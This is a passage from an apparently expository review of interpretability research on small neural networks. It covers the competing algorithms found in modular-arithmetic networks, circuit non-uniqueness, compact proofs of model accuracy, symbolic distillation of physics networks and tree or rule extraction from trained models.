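Clock and Pizza do not cover all the networks that learned the task. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones. It is unclear what most of the others compute. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found more regularity in three networks trained to add modulo 97. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5 percent of the strength of the number representations in a transformer and about 75 percent in two simpler networks.

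Whether two algorithms count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem that reconstructs a number from partial information about its remainders.

A poor choice of mathematical terms can also make a simple method look complicated. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the mess came from how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a few frequencies were enough,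 and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms in different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has a single explanation. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. This was small enough to try every possible circuit, and they searched for explanations in two ways:

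- **Circuit first.** They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that played the part of each gate. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

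As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and selecting for simplicity did not narrow them to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so these tests exclude few explanations. More demanding tasks should exclude more, and the number of explanations did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logic gates at once. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

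Several papers report the same kind of ambiguity in other networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that computed parity perfectly. The smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of non-unique circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable choices of analysis method lead to different circuits, which are not functionally interchangeable.

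For some purposes, this doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that predicts them well, as Méloux and colleagues point out. It matters more when someone uses the explanation to predict something untested. For example, Clock and Pizza give the same sums but lead to different predictions about which pairs of numbers a small disturbance would affect most.

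It may also be possible to tell whether two networks use the same method without naming the method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tried this on six known methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. For each method, the researchers built 100 transformers and compared their internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The researchers also applied the comparison to language models with up to 2.9 billion weights.

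### Measuring an explanation by the proof it shortens

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is to use it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this test works for any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of the method that produced it.

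Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, and on average they were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. They work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention rises about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one, so 40 gets roughly 12 times as much as 38.

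| Proof | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof with three numbers works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the largest number and the last number in the sequence are fixed. If the network is right when the remaining positions all hold 5, and also when they all hold 9, it is right when they hold a mixture of 5s and 9s. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because it assumes the worst ordering, and because one failed check excludes every mixture that depends on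 it from the guarantee.

The proof with two numbers also uses the explanation of how attention works. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the proof can treat them all as the most harmful one. It saves more time by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately, but this can make the result far too pessimistic. For example, one part might contribute 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another contributes −10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −10. The averaging step moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before looking for the worst cases, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

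Even the short proofs contain a lot of unexplained detail. Gross and colleagues count how many numbers a proof still needs from the network after using the explanation. The count is about a billion for the proof that runs every sequence and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the short ones, which is not much less than the network's 8,320 weights. One reason is that they found no short description of how the network copies numbers, so their proofs have to check a full table of the copying's effects. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" summarizes the network well but leaves out most of what a proof needs.

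### Why small errors weaken short proofs

An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the differences usually follow no visible pattern. A thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.03, because most of them cancel. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 1. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the overestimates multiply.

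Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so the explanation is very accurate. But the full product is slow to calculate. When they approximated each matrix separately to save time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

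A part of the network that barely affects the output can still make a proof's accuracy guarantee nearly useless. The last number in the sequence has a small direct effect on the output that bypasses attention. One short proof approximates this effect and guarantees 63.3 percent accuracy. With a cruder limit on the approximation error, the guarantee for the same network falls to 0.0003 percent.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, even a correct explanation may not lead to a short proof, and a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would be less certain but might avoid the problem.

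The addition networks show the same gap. Yip and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error of the rectangle approximation without running the network on every pair of inputs. The limit was 48 to 70 percent, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 percent. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the neurons' angles are spaced.

### Rival explanations of group operations

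Proofs have also helped to compare competing explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering with the same effect. The 120 possible reorderings form a mathematical group, as do the numbers modulo a prime under addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them, with the Clock method as a special case. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded instead that neurons respond to sets of related reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

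*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In this account, the network learns a small set of points whose positions are swapped by each reordering, and it has at least one neuron for every pair of points. This also explains why networks learn some matrix representations more often than others of the same size. The most common one needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, while a rarer one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

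Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a proof by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network is symmetric, so running it once shows how far the right answer leads the others for every input. If that lead is larger than the greatest possible difference between the idealised network and the real one, the real network's answer must also be right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took about a third as long as running every input. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half deviated from the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. A proof based on the sets of related reorderings guaranteed nothing for any network. The researchers caution that this could be partly due to the proof, since there is no fixed procedure for turning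 an explanation into a proof.

They also repeated the intervention tests from the 2023 paper on sets of reorderings, this time using a network for which that paper's explanation cannot be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing an intervention test is therefore fairly weak evidence for an explanation, while a tight proof is strong evidence.

### Attempts on larger networks

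People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce them automatically, and tests parts of it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activity in all layers as a sum of a few features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

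error after this layer ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the total error after ten layers is at most 10.23, about a thousand times the error added by one layer.

The method gave meaningful limits within single layers but no useful guarantee about the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof includes only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of a neuron's total input. Training the crosscoder to avoid overlaps raised this to 60 percent, with almost no loss in how well it described the model.

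*BlockCert* (2025) takes a more modest approach for pretrained transformers. It replaces each block of layers with an explicit substitute and attaches a certificate that a simple program can check. The certificate records how closely the substitute matches the original block on a particular set of inputs.

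## Experiments on networks trained on known physical laws

Known physical laws are useful for testing symbolic distillation, just as known programs are for testing program extraction. Researchers can also use these laws to simulate as much data as they like. Most of these experiments use particles or planets that attract or repel one another.

### Giving the force its own part of the network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles. The network takes in the state of all the particles at one moment and predicts each particle's acceleration. Its edge model computes messages, which are lists of numbers, between pairs of particles. Its node model then predicts a particle's acceleration from the sum of its incoming messages and its own state. Newtonian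 mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. However, the network's design does not require the messages to be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages will turn into forces if they have no room for anything else. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. If a particle has one neighbour, the node model converts that neighbour's message e₁ into the force f₁. For a different neighbour, it converts e₂ into f₂. If both neighbours are present, it receives e₁ + e₂ and has to output f₁ + f₂. Therefore

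node(e₁ + e₂) = node(e₁) + node(e₂)

so the node model must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force (two in a plane, three in space), this linear function can be inverted, and each component of the message is a weighted sum of the force's components. With 100 components there is no inverse, and many different messages lead to the same force.

To test this, they trained four versions of the network. The first had 100 message components and no restriction. The second, the bottleneck, had only two or three. The other two also started with 100, but one added a penalty on the size of the messages and the other added random noise to the messages and penalised informative components. The researchers then took the two or three most active components and tried to write them as weighted sums of the true forces. These are the R² values for particles in a plane:

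| Force | Unrestricted | Bottleneck | Size penalty | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as the others. For springs, their average error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the networks with a bottleneck and 0.045 for those with a size penalty. Prediction error therefore can't be used to tell which networks compute recognisable forces. Cranmer and colleagues say that the size penalty produced the closest match to the forces, but it failed completely for electric charges in both two and three dimensions.

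Next, they ran Eureqa, an older symbolic regression program, on the most active message component. For springs, with the size penalty, it returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. The springs have a natural length of 1, so the force grows in proportion to r − 1. Its horizontal part is proportional to (r − 1)Δx/r, or Δx(1 − 1/r). Apart from rounding and a tiny constant, the extracted formula equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical forces, as the argument predicts.

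The method also recovered an inverse-square law in three dimensions. For a force that switches on at a distance of 2, the formula included the condition r > 2. In a variant where each pair of particles contributes one number to the total energy, the method found the correct form for electric charges, 0.0019 q₁q₂/r. It sometimes failed, especially with networks that had not found compact messages. Cranmer and colleagues also used the method to find a new formula for dark matter.

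Fitting a formula to each part separately, instead of searching for both at once, also makes the search far faster. In their example, each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, so searching separately means testing two billion candidates instead of 10¹⁸ combinations. At a million candidates per second, that takes about half an hour instead of 32,000 years.

### A formula with a missing mass

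Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment for the same four forces in a plane and added a fifth version of the network, which starts with 100 message components and, during training, gradually removes those that vary least. They then ran PySR on two message components for each force, eight in all. PySR found the correct form for all eight in both the bottleneck and pruned networks, for six in the networks with the size penalty, and for four each in the unrestricted and noisy networks. Some of these successes are partial because the formula includes a small extra constant or only one of the two distances.

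Tan and colleagues consider pruning an improvement on the bottleneck because it does not require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. In their experiments, however, they pruned until the number of components matched the number of dimensions in the system, and it is unclear how one would know when to stop if that number were unknown.

They also noticed that the formulas for 1/r and 1/r² did not contain m₁, the particle's own mass, although the force in these simulations is proportional to both m₁ and the other particle's mass, m₂. Acceleration is force divided by m₁, so the edge model can leave out m₁ and compute each neighbour's contribution to the acceleration directly. The node model then only has to pass on the sum. The predictions are identical to those of a network whose edge model computes forces and whose node model divides their sum by m₁. The extracted formula correctly describes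 what the network computes, but anyone who read it as a force law would wrongly conclude that the force on a particle does not depend on its own mass.

### Newton's law from real orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) avoided this ambiguity by building more physics into the network. It also used real data instead of simulations, taking NASA's records of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. It trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

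Their graph network includes two of Newton's laws of motion. The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, and a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. The network is not given the masses, so training fits a number for each body's mass along with the weights, except for the Sun's, which is fixed at 1. The edge model only has to learn the force between two bodies. It can no longer output accelerations, because the accelerations of two bodies with different masses are not equal and opposite.

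After training, the network's predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2 percent on the test years. Lemos and colleagues ran PySR on 500 examples of the edge model's inputs and outputs. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score was

F = −G M₁M₂ Δx / r³

for the horizontal force, with the same form in the other two directions. Since Δx/r only gives the direction, this is Newton's inverse-square law.

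The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge model with the formula and refitted the masses. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

Some masses remained hard to estimate. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons and barely disturb the other planets, so the estimates of their masses were poor. No method could do much better with this data, however well it recovered the law.

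Lemos and colleagues emphasise that the recovery depended on prior knowledge. They assumed the laws of motion and that gravity works the same way in every direction, and they expressed distances as logarithms to help the network. The experiment shows that this method can find one missing formula when scientists already understand the rest of the system.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights and almost no built-in physics to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Transformers usually process sequences of separate symbols, called tokens, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used one token per bin. The training data contained 20 billion tokens. The transformer's predictions for solar systems outside the training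 data had an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to output the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. The new training data covered 9,000 solar systems, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They then took five random samples of 1,000 test predictions and ran PySR on each, with the two masses and the distance as inputs. The correct answer is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant factor.

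| Sample | Extracted formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles gravity, and three do not include the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts the force from the two most similar examples in the training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so neither the amount of data nor PySR's search can explain the failure.

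Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But all five samples come from one fine-tuned network, and another possible explanation is that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes its predictions. PySR would still return the best formula it could find, and that formula would vary from sample to sample. The formulas are listed without any measure of how closely they match the network's predictions, so readers cannot tell whether the network follows five different laws or no simple law at all.

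The comparison with the control is also not quite fair. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass and do not affect each other, so it is nearly impossible to infer their masses from their orbits, as with Mercury and Venus. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the control received directly but the transformer could infer only from the two labelled moments in each test system.

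Two more experiments largely answer this objection. In one, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of our solar system and rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass. The predicted forces were still poor. In the other, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. PySR then returned m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

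They also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received an orbit of 450 positions with ten of the forces filled in, and had to supply the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a formula fitted afterwards describes the fine-tuned network. A correct formula would not have proved that the original transformer contained the law of gravitation, because fine-tuning could have taught it. A wrong formula does not prove that the original lacked it, since the original may have computed something close to the force in a form that fine-tuning failed to use. The experiment measures how readily the network learns the law from new examples. Vafa and colleagues consider this more useful to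 know, because people mostly use large pretrained networks by adapting them to new tasks.

Their main test, the inductive bias probe, asks this question without fitting any formula. Newtonian mechanics says that everything about the future of an orbit depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned this should treat two orbits alike when their states are alike. The probe works as follows:

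1. Take 100 orbits and label a point on each with a number that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of its components.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these labels and record its predictions for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels, each based on a different weighted sum.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the predictions are across all the copies.
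5. Do the same with a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the two sets of similarities.

The transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. On Othello, the probe gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The first measures whether the network makes the same predictions for move sequences that lead to the same board, and the second measures whether it makes different predictions for different boards. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9 percent of its top predictions were legal moves.

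An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, which raises doubts about what the probe measures. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks to tell which colour had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. Pretraining had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect. However, Vafa and colleagues found that, across several kinds of network, a ratio of the two scores correlates with performance on such tasks (0.46 to 0.97).

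Another Othello experiment suggests that the networks instead learn just enough to make their predictions. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. It had kept the information it needed to predict the next move. Similarly, a network trained to predict orbits only needs to learn enough to continue an orbit, which may not include forces.

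### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) offers an explanation for the transformer's failure, starting with the bins. Each bin is a token, which the transformer represents by a list of numbers. These numbers start out random, so the lists for two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for two distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

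Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and estimated each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its list, with an R² of about 0.86. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, so the typical error was about 11 times that distance, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A network with position errors this large cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone an inverse-square force.

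This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The transformer's predictions were far more precise than an error of that size would allow, so it must store precise positions in some form that a weighted sum cannot read. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be non-linear, and point out that better settings produce a good linear one. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

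where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues trace that result to accumulating errors. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors can grow until the predicted path runs into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

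Even this network did not work mainly with forces. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could use. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and looked for weighted sums of internal activity that matched either the force or the shape of the orbit. Kepler's first law says that a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so they described the shape by the ellipse's length, width and orientation.

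| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error of long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The network with 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. Its predictions were better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. For example, if each coordinate has an error of 0.01, a velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is wrong by about 0.07 in each direction, or 7 percent of the speed on a circular orbit of radius 1 in their units. Errors in 100 positions largely cancel when the network fits a single curve to all of them.

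A researcher who trained both networks and kept the one with the lower test error would therefore keep the one that encodes ellipses. Distilling it might well produce a correct formula, because an ellipse is the exact path of a single planet around a fixed sun. But Newton's law also covers comets that pass close to Jupiter, whose paths are not ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect only the force-based network to handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

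The high R² for the force is also less impressive than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a simple combination of the next, current and previous positions, so a network that predicts the next position well from the current and previous ones must contain something close to the force. The task was also easier than the original one because every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network never had to infer it from an orbit.

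The network did not discover the law of gravitation either. Liu and colleagues needed the true forces, calculated from Newton's law, to find the right weighted sum of activity. The idea of limiting the network to two positions also came from knowing what kind of equation governs the orbits. Someone without this knowledge would not have known which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding symbolic regression to search the network's activity for simple laws. In the graph network of Lemos and colleagues, PySR did produce a formula without being given the correct one, but only after the researchers had chosen which part of the network to apply it to.

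### Heat, friction and chaos

Tan and colleagues also extracted formulas from physics-informed networks, whose training penalises violations of a known differential equation. They gave each network only ten data points, then used the trained network to generate 5,000 more for PySR.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading along a rod | sin(3.142x) · exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · exp(−1.981t) |
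| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator slowed by friction | 1.005 exp(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | exp(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

These formulas are solutions to differential equations that the researchers supplied, not laws. For heat and waves, though, the network had to estimate one constant. The true heat constant was 0.200; the network estimated 0.196, and the extracted formula implies 0.201. All three formulas have a complexity of 13, which happens to match the true heat and wave solutions, so the results do not show whether PySR's usual selection rule would have chosen them.

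For real machines, the exact law of friction is usually unknown. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) built a network with one part for energy-conserving motion and another for friction. The friction part can only remove energy from a moving system, so it cannot learn effects that belong to the other part. They tested the network on a real double pendulum and an industrial robot. The formulas they extracted from the robot's network remained highly accurate and ran faster than the network. Because there is no known formula to compare them with, these results are evidence that the formulas are accurate, but not that they are the true law.

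Tan and colleagues used a harder test in which the right variables were hidden. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion, in which tiny differences grow rapidly:

x′ = 10(y − x)

y′ = x(28 − z) − y

z′ = xy − 2.7z

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and so on. They simulated one long trajectory and mixed its three variables into ten measurements using random weights. Their network compresses the ten measurements back to three numbers with a linear layer, predicts how these change, and converts the result back to ten. PySR then replaced the middle part with three formulas.

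The network did better than the formulas on the second half of the trajectory it was trained on. Its mean squared error was 8.18, compared with 15.65 for the formulas and 12.66 after the researchers retrained the linear layers to suit the formulas. All three errors are below 0.2 percent of the variance in the data. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned piecemeal rules for its single training trajectory. A Lorenz trajectory soon settles into a two-lobed shape and stays there, so a random starting point is probably unlike anything in the training data. Restricting PySR to addition, subtraction and multiplication, the only operations the true equations need, may also have helped the formulas.

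The extracted formulas reproduce the two-lobed shape but are not the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues say this is because the network represents the system with its own three variables and did not learn the motion exactly. Two of the three formulas contain products of three factors, such as x₁x₂². These terms must come from errors in the network or the search, because the Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together and a linear change of variables cannot alter that. The formulas still predict new trajectories better than the network does.

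## Comparisons of extracted trees, rules and formulas on real datasets

Nobody knows the right formula for a hospital's records or a city's house prices, but researchers can still compare a network trained on such data with the model they extract from it and with a simple model they fit directly to the data. If the direct model predicts just as well, someone who only wants a readable predictor doesn't need the network.

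### Trees grown from extra examples

An ordinary decision-tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. For example, the Cleveland heart-disease dataset has 303 patients. If researchers set a tenth aside for testing and the first three tests each split the rest evenly, only about 34 patients are left at each node where the algorithm has to choose a fourth test. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got round this with TREPAN, which generates as many extra patients as it needs and uses the network to label them:

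1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's answer, and estimate how the values of each input are distributed.
2. Pick the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most. The score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 20 percent of the inputs and 30 percent disagreement scores 0.06, ahead of one with 5 percent and 50 percent, which scores 0.025.
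3. Gather at least 1,000 examples that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf. If the training data contain too few, draw random values for each input that satisfy those tests, and label the new examples with the network.
4. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers, then try to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Stop splitting a leaf when nearly all its examples get the same answer. Stop altogether at a size limit, which was 15 tests in these experiments.

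Craven and Shavlik compared the results with trees built directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Direct tree accuracy | Fidelity of extracted tree | Tests in extracted tree | Tests in direct tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
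| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data on every dataset, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A direct method that also used m-of-n tests reached only 74.6 percent accuracy on heart disease, so these tests don't explain the advantage. M-of-n tests are also longer, so the extracted trees were not always shorter to write out.

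On the promoters dataset, the extracted tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The two disagreed on 14.3 percent of cases, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right each time. The network was three points more accurate, so it was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7 percent of all cases, while the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7 percent. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of cases in total, so the tree gave the right answer on about 60 percent of the network's mistakes, which makes it a poor guide to where the network goes wrong even though it predicts well.

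TREPAN draws each input separately, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between inputs. For each leaf, their algorithm samples only from the part of the mixture that reaches it. They proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This convergence makes the extracted tree more stable but doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because even the tree built from unlimited data may match the network poorly.

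The table shows their results for neural networks. CART is an ordinary tree algorithm that doesn't use the extra sampling. The first three rows give F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases and are best at 1. The last two rows give mean squared errors, which are best at 0.

| Dataset | Network against true answers | Active sampling against network | CART against network |
|---|---|---|---|
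| Breast cancer (F1) | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease (F1) | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (F1) | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 13.77 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades (error) | 6.60 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Active sampling did better in every row, though often only slightly. The comparison measures only fidelity, so it does not show how much accuracy the trees lost against the true answers. In their main example, Bastani and colleagues extracted 31-node trees from a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk. The forest's own F1 score was only 0.24, so even a perfect copy would have predicted diabetes poorly.

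Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose queries. *TabKD* (2026) divides each input into ranges and generates examples to cover the combinations of ranges for every pair of inputs. It agreed with the original model more closely than five other methods in 14 of 16 tests.

### What a fidelity score can hide

Exact conversion loses no fidelity, but on real data the result can be far too long to read. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) took a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and converted it into an exact list of rules. The network had just nine hidden neurons, but the list had 12,802 rules. Removing every rule that no training example satisfied left 553. These agreed with the network on 99.2 percent of test cases and were 85.1 percent accurate, compared with 85.4 percent for the network.

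A decision tree trained on the true answers, without using the network, agreed with the network on 94.1 percent of cases. A simplified version of TREPAN that imitated the network's answers but generated no extra examples reached 94.9 percent. Two models that are both usually right will usually agree, so a fidelity of 95 percent is hard to interpret unless we also know how well an independent model would have scored.

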